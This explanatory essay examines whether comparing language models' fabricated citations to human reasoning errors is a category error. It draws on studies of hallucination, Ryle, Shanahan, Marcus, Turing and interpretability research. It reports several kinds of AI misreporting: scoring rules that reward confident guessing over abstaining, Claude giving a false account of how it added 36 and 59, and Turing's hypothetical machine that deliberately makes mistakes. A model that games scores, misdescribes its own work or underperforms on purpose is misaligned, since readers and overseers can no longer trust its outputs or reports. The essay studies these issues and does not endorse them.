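# Is it a category error to compare the mistakes of language models with human reasoning?

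## How a language model comes to cite a source that does not exist

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes cite publications that do not exist. Typically, a user asks a model without a search tool for a paper that supports some claim, and the model returns a plausible author, title, journal and year for a paper that nobody wrote. Many people react as they would to a research assistant who had done the same, and say the model should have noticed that it did not know of a source. Others think this reaction rests on a category error, which means treating something as a kind of thing it is not, so that what one says about it is misplaced and not merely false. Settling the matter takes both philosophy and some knowledge of how a model produces a reference.

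Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that sorts customers by how recently they bought, how often they buy and how much they spend. The model returned a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with a journal name and volume, issue and page numbers. The article does not exist, although some of the surnames belong to real researchers, the journal is real, and the title begins like that of a real article. The rest of the title and the numbers do not match any real publication.

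### How the text is made

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which reaches a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. Because of this random draw, called sampling, the same question can get different answers. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, requesting an answer only "if you know". It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

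The model also generated the marketing reference from left to right. The citation format puts surnames first, so the model produced those and then computed a title to follow them. Nothing in the procedure requires the model to select an existing paper before it writes the first surname. This hardly matters for a very famous paper, because the correct continuation is so probable at each step that the model reproduces the true reference. When the paper is obscure, many continuations are plausible, and the model can take a surname from one paper and a journal from another.

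The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, regardless of the order in which it produces words. They think it explains little to say that the model is only autocomplete, as popular explanations often do. A human speaker also produces one word at a time, and any system that assigns probabilities to whole texts thereby assigns them to next words.

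Developers then post-train the model to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic graders prefer, so that it answers a request for a paper with a reference rather than just any likely continuation of the request. The request seems to trigger the reference. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models the same topical questions with and without a request for references. None of the 3,030 answers to prompts without that request contained a formal citation.

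Post-training can also teach a model to abstain, which means declining to give an answer or a source when it lacks the information. Whether it does depends on what the graders reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that most popular tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns zero, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If the test instead deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error, the average becomes *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *t*. With *t* at 0.75, an error loses three points, and a guess scores better on average than abstaining only if it is more than 75% likely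 to be right.

A developer who picks models by accuracy alone will tend to pick the ones that guess. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than its GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

Many current models also generate a reasoning trace, which is working text produced before the final answer by the same token-by-token process. A trace helps when the model can work out the missing information. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and answered 1. But a model can't work out a page number from the prompt. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had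 nine open models produce 108,000 references from memory, and models trained on R1's output generally did worse. When the prompt asked for fifteen references at once, the ordinary version of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters reached 2.9% overall accuracy, and the R1-trained version reached 0.4%. These models are small, and the extra training rather than the trace may have lowered their accuracy, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

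The errors described so far occur when a model recalls a reference from its parameters. Some systems instead search an index of real publications and place the records they find in the model's prompt. According to *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), a model may still corrupt or invent bibliographic data while it processes these search results. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes a safeguard against this that academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind appear to use. Each retrieved record carries a tag, the model includes the tags in its answer, and an ordinary script checks every tag against the retrieved set. Tay ran 100 references from those two tools through a checker and found minor errors but no invented works.

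### Why a false reference looks right

*GhostCite* (2026), a large study of citation validity, attributes the ease of imitating citations to their rigid templates. Author, year, title, journal and volume recur in the same order and with the same punctuation throughout the training text, but the details of any one reference may appear there only a few times or never. A model can therefore format references almost perfectly and still get many of their details wrong. When Chen and colleagues switched among eight citation styles, error rates changed by less than four percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Error rates depended far more on the type of detail. When asked for fifteen references at once, the strongest model they tested got about 40% of the titles and 13% of the author lists right.

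Kalai and colleagues prove a theorem about this contrast between patterns and particulars. Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. Now imagine a sorting task in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the sorter, if one counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The theorem links the model's mistakes in sorting to its mistakes in writing:

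error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold departs from their true share in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, so the bound depends mainly on the error rate in sorting. Spelling has a pattern, so a good model easily sorts correct from incorrect spelling and seldom misspells. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text does not contain a given birthday, sorting can be little better than a coin toss. The error rate in sorting is then near one half, and the formula puts the error rate in writing near one. The theory also gives a rule of thumb that, for such arbitrary facts, a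 pretrained model should get wrong at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about a fifth wrong.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), the earlier paper on which the theorem builds, warns against applying this directly to references. Articles and books tend to appear in the training text more than once, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why pretraining should lead to false output about such facts. The theoretical minimum rate of false references may thus be close to zero.

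Actual models sit well above that minimum. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and told it to leave blank any field it was unsure of. Of the 100 records, 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some detail wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the records that matched real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75). It turned upward at around 90 citations, and near-verbatim reproduction began only near 1,200. The study covers one model and one discipline, and uses citation counts as a proxy for appearances in the training text. Still, most papers never come near 1,200 citations. Rarity still seems to explain the errors, but reliable recall takes a great many mentions rather than the few that the theory alone implies. Naser's results are consistent with this, since all ten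 models produced a larger share of false references when asked for "recent" works than for "seminal" ones.

A user may ask for a paper that supports one particular claim when nobody has published one. Any reference the model gives will then be either invented or irrelevant, and the only correct response is to give no reference. Repetition of real references in the training data cannot solve this problem.

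### Fabricated citations and other faults

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes fabricated citations that recombine surnames typical of a field into author lists that belong to no paper, or pair a respectable journal with a title it never published. Some titles come close to paraphrasing real ones. Each part looks plausible at a glance, so a reader can discover the fabrication only by searching for the full reference.

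Citing a real work with the wrong year or a missing co-author is a lesser fault than inventing one, and a reader can usually still find the paper. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) treats corrupted details separately from invention. Tay adds that such errors often come from the index that a search tool consults, in which case the model has only copied them. But the two categories can be hard to separate. If a citation has the right authors and a close paraphrase of the real title, one researcher will record it as garbled and another as invented. This is a reason for caution with published fabrication rates, such as Naser's, which range from 11.4% to 56.8% depending on the model.

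A citation can also give the correct details of a real paper that does not support the claim. A catalogue search will not catch this error, because it only confirms that the paper exists. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort the ways a citing sentence can misrepresent its source into nine categories. In one example, the source discusses the difficulties of sentiment analysis on Twitter, and the citing sentence extends the finding to all social media.

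Suppose the user had added the instruction "cite no source if unknown". A fabricated citation clearly breaks this citation rule. A wrong page number is a less clear breach, because the model reproduced enough of the record to identify the work, and a paper the model misread is hardly unknown to it. Fabricated citations are therefore the clearest case for testing claims about models and rules.

### The dispute

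The complaint is that the model should have noticed it had no source. A competent person who looks for a source and finds none says so. Kalai and colleagues make a similar comparison when they describe three chatbots that gave confident but wrong expansions of the acronym PGGB instead of abstaining "as a reliable human assistant would".

The objection to this complaint is that it misunderstands what kind of thing a model is. A person can search their memory and find nothing, whereas a model computes likely tokens in the same way whether or not the resulting reference is real. *What People Think LLMs Are Good At*, a post on a personal blog, calls it a "category mistake" to say that an AI "knows" Burundi is south of Rwanda, even when it answers correctly. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) argues more cautiously that models lack the intent and awareness that would let them recognize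 a false output, and that their errors therefore differ in kind from human misinformation. Critics often call the complaint anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human, but the label does not establish whether a particular attribution is mistaken.

The usual reply is based on the citation rule. A model that gives a source when it has one, and gives none when it doesn't, must somehow tell the two cases apart. On this view, applying the rule shows that the model understands it, so people can fairly hold the model to it.

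People often make these arguments without noticing that they are about three different questions. The first is whether it makes sense to compare a model's mistake with a person's when different processes produced them. The second is whether the mistakes are alike, which no argument about categories can settle. The third is what we could conclude if a model followed the citation rule.

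## The objection that different processes make the comparison a category error

People who raise this objection seldom write out the whole argument. In its strongest form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two systems can produce similar outputs by different processes.
2. Words such as "reasoned", "forgot" and "should have known" describe the process behind an output.
3. A language model's process is not of the kind these words describe.
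4. So it is misplaced to expect from a model the behaviour that reasoning would produce, such as noticing that it has no source.

Hardly anyone disputes that similar outputs can have different origins. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle points out that a parrot might make the same remark as a humorist, in the same situation, without anyone crediting it with a sense of humour.

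The premise about words is plausible for some of them. If a librarian forgot a reference, she must once have known it. If she reasoned her way to a conclusion, she must have reached it from some grounds, so even a correct guess doesn't count as reasoning. "Should have known" works differently. People say it of a colleague who gave the matter no thought, and they mean that he fell short of what he ought to have done. The complaint that a model should have noticed it lacked a source is the same kind of remark. An objector must therefore also assume that only a reasoner can fall short of such a standard, but people expect correct sums from a pocket calculator without supposing that it reasons.

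The premise that models and people use different processes needs evidence. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) gives a typical defence of it. The paper argues that models often continue "smoke" with "fire" because the two words frequently occur together in the training text, whereas people draw on an understanding of how fires produce smoke. On this account, a model's inference is purely statistical, and its output looks like reasoning because the training text contains patterns left by people's reasoning. This is a claim about what happens inside a model, and token-by-token output alone cannot establish it.

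### Ryle's category mistake

Ryle coined the term "category mistake" and illustrated it with a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge. The visitor sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, and then asks where the University is. He takes the University to be another building, when it is the way everything he has already seen is organised. A child makes the same mistake if he watches a division's battalions, batteries and squadrons march past and then asks when the division is coming.

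A category mistake differs from an ordinary falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* contrasts "The number two is blue" with "Two is odd". Both ascribe to the number a property it lacks, but "Two is odd" is simply false, while "The number two is blue" is also strange, and so is its denial, "The number two isn't blue". Ryle used this kind of strangeness to sort things into categories. "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" makes sense and "Saturday is in bed" does not, so Ryle and Saturday belong to different categories.

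Philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with category mistakes. Ryle thought them meaningless, and most philosophers of the 1940s and 1950s agreed. W. V. Quine thought that view was "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". No definition of category mistakes satisfies everyone, and whether a sentence sounds odd can depend on what the audience takes for granted. "The priest is pregnant" sounds like a category mistake only to people who assume that all priests are men. "The model forgot the reference" may be a similar case. It will sound absurd to someone already convinced that models have nothing like a memory, but that reaction isn't independent evidence that they are right.

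The premise that "reasoned" describes a process behind the output comes close to the doctrine Ryle invented the term "category mistake" to attack. That doctrine was Descartes' picture of the mind as a hidden second machine that drives the body. Ryle thought philosophers who accept it are like the visitor, because they look behind intelligent behaviour for an extra set of inner events. In the book's opening chapter, *Descartes' myth*, he traces the picture to the assumption that intelligent and unintelligent behaviour must differ in their causes. He rejected that assumption and held that a performance is intelligent because of how someone carries it out.

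In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett observes that a financial genius can know everything worth knowing about bank balances and have no idea how banks maintain them. If mental words work like that, people can know that a colleague forgot something without knowing anything about how memory works.

An objector can use Ryle's term without accepting his theory of mind, but must then argue for the premise about words rather than rely on Ryle's authority. Ryle's theory does not automatically favour the models, since he also gives the parrot no credit.

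### Three charges under one name

Someone who calls the comparison a category error may be making any of three charges, which depend on different premises. The strict charge is that mental words do not apply to models at all. The explanatory charge is that the words apply but explain nothing. The predictive charge is that expectations based on people are misleading when the speaker is a model.

Norman Lewis comes close to the strict charge in spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026). He wants writers to say "unsupported output" instead of "hallucinates", and to refer to success conditions that engineers specify instead of "goals". But even he thinks it is generally harmless to say in casual speech that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen. He objects when people forget the "as if" and start to draw philosophical conclusions from the metaphor.

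To support the strict charge, an objector must treat the premise about words as a truth about their meaning, so that nothing can count as reasoning without the right kind of process. The objector also needs a stronger premise about process than that models lack the right kind. If they merely lack it, "the model reasoned" is false, but so is "the librarian reasoned" when she only guessed, and that is not a category mistake. The objector must show that a model is the wrong sort of thing either to reason or to fail to reason, as Saturday is the wrong sort of thing to be in bed or out of it. If that is right, people who ask why the model didn't notice are making the same kind of mistake as Ryle's visitor. The premise that similar outputs can have different origins adds nothing to this argument and only helps to explain why people make the mistake.

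*What People Think LLMs Are Good At* applies the objection to one explanation of a model's mistake. A mathematician asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that writes research reports, whether the average age of authors in a mathematics journal had changed over time. He judged the report to be made up and tried to work out how the tool had gone wrong. He thought it had found an article calling mathematics "a young man's game", then looked at five or six papers while claiming to be comprehensive, and filled in a narrative. The blogger replies that these are the steps a junior researcher would take, and that the model had only generated probable words.

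Here the argument needs the premise that an output does not reveal its process, and the factual claim that the model's process is different. The meaning of "reasoned" hardly matters. But the blogger has not shown that the mathematician was wrong. Deep Research does search the web, so it may well have opened that article and only a handful of papers, and a log of its searches would show whether it did. If the mathematician's explanation is false, it is an ordinary mistake, like blaming a fever on the wrong infection. It differs from the mistake of Ryle's visitor, who could not have found out where the University was by checking a log.

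Mental words can also fail to explain a mistake because they only redescribe it. "It forgot the paper" may add nothing to "it got the reference wrong". By contrast, Niimi found that a paper's citation count helps to predict such errors.

People who make the predictive charge worry about what readers will rely on. A colleague who supplies a volume, an issue and page numbers has usually had the article in front of him, so readers treat such detail as a sign of care. GPT-4.1 supplied all of it for the nonexistent marketing article. The charge assumes both that similar outputs can have different origins and that different processes lead to different behaviour. The second claim does not follow automatically from the first, since two calculators with different circuits can agree on every sum. Only experiments on errors can show how far people and models diverge, and the results so far are mixed.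 *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), for example, reports human-like categories of error in models but weaker and less consistent effects of order.

A person who expects a cat to fetch sticks is wrong about cats but hasn't made a category error. Similarly, a reader who trusts a model's page numbers is only wrong about models. The predictive charge depends on the comparison making sense, because nobody could discover that models err differently from people without comparing them. Of the three charges, only the strict one is about a category error in Ryle's sense.

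### What Marcus and Shanahan argue

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models, objects to people who excuse a model's inventions by saying that humans make things up too. In *Humans versus Machines*, he lists reasons why people say false things: they lie, misremember, fail to think, are on drugs or are mentally ill. He argues that a model's errors result from "a different underlying process". A model has no intentions, ego or financial interests, so it doesn't lie. It produces both true and false statements by reconstructing which words are likely in a context, so even perfect data would leave some errors. Marcus adds that models cannot tell truth from falsehood, have no reliable way of reasoning and cannot check their own work.

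Most of what Marcus says falls under the explanatory charge. He has a good case for a stricter charge only with the word "lie", because a lie requires an intention to deceive. The rest is a list of abilities that models lack, and such a list makes sense only if a model is the sort of thing that might have had them.

His point that a single process produces both right and wrong answers proves less than it seems to. A pupil who uses the same school method to add long columns of figures gets some totals right and others wrong, but is still calculating. The claim that models never check what they say also applies better to a model answering from its parameters than to a search tool that checks every citation tag against the records it has retrieved.

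In *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be*, written after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, Marcus argues that models "sound like us, but they don't think like us", and that a user can never tell in advance when the imitation will be good enough. He compares this to cars and rockets, which both have a compartment that separates passengers from the means of propulsion but carry people in different ways. His evidence includes lawyers who keep citing nonexistent cases and a GPT-5 list of Canadian prime ministers that names Jean Chrétien twice and dates William Lyon Mackenzie King's death before his birth. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these individual errors are weak evidence about current models.

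More tellingly, Marcus holds models to a human standard and finds that they fail it. He says any sensible person could have avoided the errors about prime ministers with a five-second search of Wikipedia, and that basic common sense forbids citing a case that doesn't exist. Anyone who accepts the strict charge would have to reject this comparison too. Marcus advises developers not to take comfort from errors that superficially resemble human ones, because a model still needs fixing even if people also make mistakes.

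The claim about Burundi that the same blog post calls a "category mistake" goes back to Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, whose argument is narrower. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it is Burundi. She then asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Bob understands that a person is asking him, wants to tell her something, and could consult a book or ask somebody better informed. BOT's software inserts Alice's question into a script of a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable assistant, and the model continues the script with likely words.

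Shanahan allows that the model might in some sense know that "Burundi" is likely to come next, but he calls it "a profound category mistake" to confuse this with knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He points out that one can know that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but the idea of knowing *that twinkle twinkle little* doesn't make sense. This is a category mistake much as Ryle understood it, because a fact about word order is a different sort of thing from a fact about Africa.

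But Shanahan says this only of the bare model, without the software that turns it into a chatbot. When he asks whether the whole dialogue system has beliefs, he writes, "There is no category error here." He still thinks a system as simple as BOT has no beliefs, because it cannot take part in the human practice of checking statements against a shared world. A better system might have that ability. The blog post relied on an article by the journalist Josh Dzieza, who paraphrased Shanahan in terms of what "the AI" knows and so lost the distinction between the model and the system.

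Shanahan finds it harder to settle whether a model reasons than whether it has beliefs, because the validity of an argument doesn't depend on its subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and nobody needs access to the world to see it. His reason for not applying the word "belief" to BOT therefore doesn't rule out applying "reasoning" to it. But he worries about whether to trust the result, because a model imitates well-formed arguments from its training text or its prompt, whereas a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, computes in steps that mirror the logic of the problem. He leaves open the possibility that someone might reverse engineer a model and find a mechanism that follows the logic faithfully.

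Two years later he published a clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), because readers had wrongly taken him to say that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and so cannot have beliefs. When he writes that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be if a person said the same thing. He finds it natural to say that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of", which is a fair description of many fabricated citations.

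According to Shanahan, the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like one where someone wonders whether a pot is full of water, goes to look, and changes what they say as a result. A chatbot that only exchanges text is some way from doing this. Image input and the ability to retrieve web pages or run code bring a system closer, and a robot body brings it closer still. Each step reduces the need for caution in using the word.

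A graded view like this leaves little room for the strict charge that comparing whole systems with people is a category error, because category errors such as "Saturday is in bed" do not come in degrees. It also suggests that the complaint about invented sources fits a chatbot that can search for the paper better than a model that can answer only from its parameters.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

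Researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, have since done some of the reverse engineering that Shanahan had in mind. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of units called features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9. For a given prompt, they traced which features activated which others on the way to the output. They then suppressed or swapped groups of features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as they had predicted from the trace.

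Researchers found two paths working in parallel when a language model was given the prompt 36 + 59. On one path, which approximates the sum, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together the paths yield 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

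When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The trace for that answer showed the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do them directly through training, without an explanation to copy.

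This is a clear example of different processes producing similar outputs, and it supports the explanatory charge. Claude's explanation that it carried the one is a false account of how it reached 95. Similarly, a model's statement that it searched its memory and found a paper is poor evidence that any such search took place.

The example gives less support to the premise that a model's process is the wrong kind for words like "reasoned". Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude with the standard algorithm for addition, and did not trace what goes on in people who add in their heads. They also note that Claude has memorised the table of one-digit sums, as many people have. A shopper might well think "a bit over ninety, and six and nine end in a five, so ninety-five". People would still say that the shopper had worked out the total, because "worked out" doesn't imply using the standard algorithm.

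Claude's false report about its own thinking does not make it different in kind from people, who are also bad at describing how they think. Ryle describes a wit who can make good jokes and spot bad ones but cannot give anyone a recipe for joking. He also mentions Freud's evidence that people vigorously deny impulses that move them. Anthropic remarks in its summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), that even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how their own brains work.

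People may still report their own reasoning more accurately than models do. Someone who has just added two numbers on paper can usually say correctly whether they carried, because they took that step deliberately. Claude's reports sometimes match its workings too. When it had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, the researchers found features for the intermediate step it wrote down, the square root of 64. But when it needed the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, and they found no trace of it. These few examples are not enough to establish how often models describe their own reasoning accurately, or whether people do better on comparable tasks.

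Other results from the same study count against the premise about process, at least if it means that a model only produces words that tend to occur together. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised that sentence, but the trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin, alongside a more direct route. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer became Sacramento, which shows that the model was using the intermediate step.

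The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 also becomes active when Claude predicts the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Other features represent roughly when the journal began. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, the correct year. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So a model can calculate a year that we might have expected it to copy. It could presumably do the same for an article that does not exist, which may be one reason the details of a fabricated citation can fit together so well.

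All this evidence comes from one model, now two years old. The researchers' method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose cases in which it worked. The stand-in also reproduces the original model imperfectly. Their traces are good evidence that particular mechanisms exist, but only weak evidence of how much of a model's behaviour those mechanisms explain.

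Better traces alone would not settle whether the premise is true, because philosophers disagree about what reasoning requires. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) draws on a theory by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who wanted an account of inference that would also cover infants and animals without language. Buckner holds that inference, in its simplest form, is a judgement that one thing is similar enough to another to belong with it, which makes it a refined kind of association. On that theory, models can make inferences, and associating "smoke" with "fire" might even be a primitive example. Someone who thinks that inference means applying rules will want evidence that the model applies them internally.

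*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite errors. People impressed by fluent text take it as proof of human-like understanding, and their opponents take next-token prediction as proof that there is no understanding at all. To avoid the second error, someone who claims that the comparison is strictly a category error has to say which feature of human thought the word "reasoned" requires, and why a system without that feature could not even fail to reason. Insisting on the human mechanism simply because it is human would be what some philosophers call mechanistic chauvinism, denying a system an ability because it exercises that ability in a non-human way.

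## The reply that a shared standard does not need a shared process

A bank expects a clerk and a spreadsheet to produce the same total, even though they calculate it differently. Readers can likewise expect a reference to lead to a real publication, whether a person or a language model wrote it. People who defend comparing models with humans can therefore accept that the processes differ and still deny that this makes the comparison a category error.

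### Turing's imitation game

The objection about process is older than language models. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and tries to work out which is which. Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but lose the game because what it does is "very different from what a man does". He thought this objection was very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine plays well.

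Turing worried that the imitation game might be unfair to machines, because a machine that thinks differently from humans could lose. Losing therefore does not show that a machine cannot think. People who now object to comparing models with humans start from the same difference in process but use it to argue against the machines.

One of Turing's sample questions for the imitation game asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer, given after about thirty seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later says that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes, because perfect accuracy would give it away. The game therefore measures resemblance to a person, mistakes included. Someone who looks up a reference cares only about whether the work exists. By that standard, a model does no better if the references it makes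 up resemble those a tired scholar might produce.

Turing also answered the objection that a machine cannot really make mistakes because it only does what its design dictates. He distinguished errors of functioning, where a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine depart from its design, from errors of conclusion, where a machine types something false. An error of conclusion is possible only when someone attaches a meaning to the output, as readers of a bibliography routinely do. GPT-4.1's reference to a nonexistent marketing article was an error of conclusion, because it could be false without any component failing.

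He also noticed that critics are seldom impressed by a description of how a machine could do something they had thought it couldn't. The method has to be mechanical, so they find it "rather base". Someone who dismisses an answer because the model "only predicts the next token" may be reacting in the same way, unless they can explain why such prediction could never amount to reasoning.

### Functionalism

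Turing offered no theory of why a difference in process might not matter, but philosophers developed one in the last third of the twentieth century. That theory is functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* defines as the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on the role it plays in a system, not on its internal constitution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares mental states to mousetraps. Anything that traps or kills mice counts as a mousetrap. Likewise, if the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, anything that does so in a suitable system counts as a memory.

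Pain is the usual example. Suppose that in humans the activity of nerve fibres called C-fibres plays the role of pain, in that injury causes it and it makes people want relief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes imaginary Martians in whom a silicon-based state plays the same role. A functionalist would say they can be in pain too. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, because different physical states can realise, or make up, the same mental state.

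This answers the objection that models are made of the wrong material. The objection that they run the wrong procedure is harder to answer, because a role can include how internal states affect one another as well as inputs and outputs. Much then depends on how finely one describes the role. If remembering a reference only requires storing it and producing it later, GPT-4.1 remembers the most heavily cited papers. If it also requires some way of registering that nothing is stored, researchers would have to find out whether the model has a state that does this, though the state would not have to be made of neurons.

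A defender of the comparison also does not need functionalism, which remains controversial. One can say that a reference is false and should not have been in the answer without any theory of mental states. Functionalism matters to people who also want to say that the model forgot or reasoned badly.

### Competence and performance

Much of the recent argument is about how to interpret test results. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2026) argue that people who study models guard against anthropomorphism but neglect the opposite mistake, which they call anthropocentric bias. This means judging a model by human standards without justifying those standards, and refusing to recognise a genuine ability that differs substantially from the human one.

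Millière and Rathkopf's case relies on a distinction that they trace to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is what a system is able to do under good conditions, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. A student can do well in an exam without competence by cheating, or do badly despite knowing the subject because of panic. To avoid assuming that models have knowledge, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. The standard can then be the same for a person and a model, even if they meet it by different computations.

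When psychologists study people, they distinguish performance from competence, because a person can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, or fail it despite having that ability. With models, researchers use the distinction almost exclusively to discount good performance. Millière and Rathkopf think this encourages what they call auxiliary oversight, the assumption that a model that fails a test of some ability must lack the ability, when something else may have caused the failure.

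A test may require skills beyond the one it is meant to measure. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better. Hu and Frank compared this method with directly measuring the probabilities that models assigned to the two sentences, and the direct measure often gave better results. A system could be sensitive to grammar but lack the additional skill of answering questions about it.

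Too little computation can also make a model fail. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat an internal step many times before it produces a word. One test sentence described someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but needed larger jars because the (blank) were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks".

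Memorised answers may also interfere with a general method. Nanda and colleagues studied models trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. They found that a general algorithm had already formed inside a model while leftover memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums.

Mechanistic chauvinists discount a model's successes because its methods are not human. Millière and Rathkopf reply that a model can add if it has learned a general algorithm for addition, even one somewhat different from the one people use, because the algorithm also works for sums the model has never seen. A model that had only memorised an enormous table of sums could not add, because it could not handle a sum missing from the table. Millière and Rathkopf judge a computation by how general and flexible it is, however little it resembles human thought. The two parallel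 paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 look like a real case of an unfamiliar method, although tracing one sum cannot show how general the method is.

They consider the reply that human cognition is the only proper standard, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking in language and models learn from human text. They accept human cognition as a place to start looking, but do not want its features to become necessary conditions for reasoning. If the definition of reasoning includes a fact about brain tissue, it is logically impossible for a computer to reason, and no experiment can be relevant to the question. A supporter of the strict charge might welcome this result, since a category error is supposed to be a matter of logic. But that supporter would still have to justify the definition, and the fact that humans reason with brain tissue is not enough.

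### Two disputed tests

It is often hard to tell whether a failure reveals a missing ability. Millière and Rathkopf discuss two disputes over models from the early 2020s. The models are long out of date, but the disputes still illustrate what a fair comparison requires.

In nested sentences such as "The dogs that the farmer that the neighbours like owns bark", each verb has to agree with the right noun, sometimes across several intervening words. Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people did better than language models at this kind of agreement. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received no introduction to the task. He tested language models again with a few examples in the prompt, to match the help the people had been given. The models then did as well as the people or better, even on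 sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

Lakretz and colleagues had in effect compared people who were trained on the task with models that were given no examples. A critic could say that adding examples taught the models the task, but the training could have done the same for the people, and a handful of examples can hardly teach a model English grammar from nothing.

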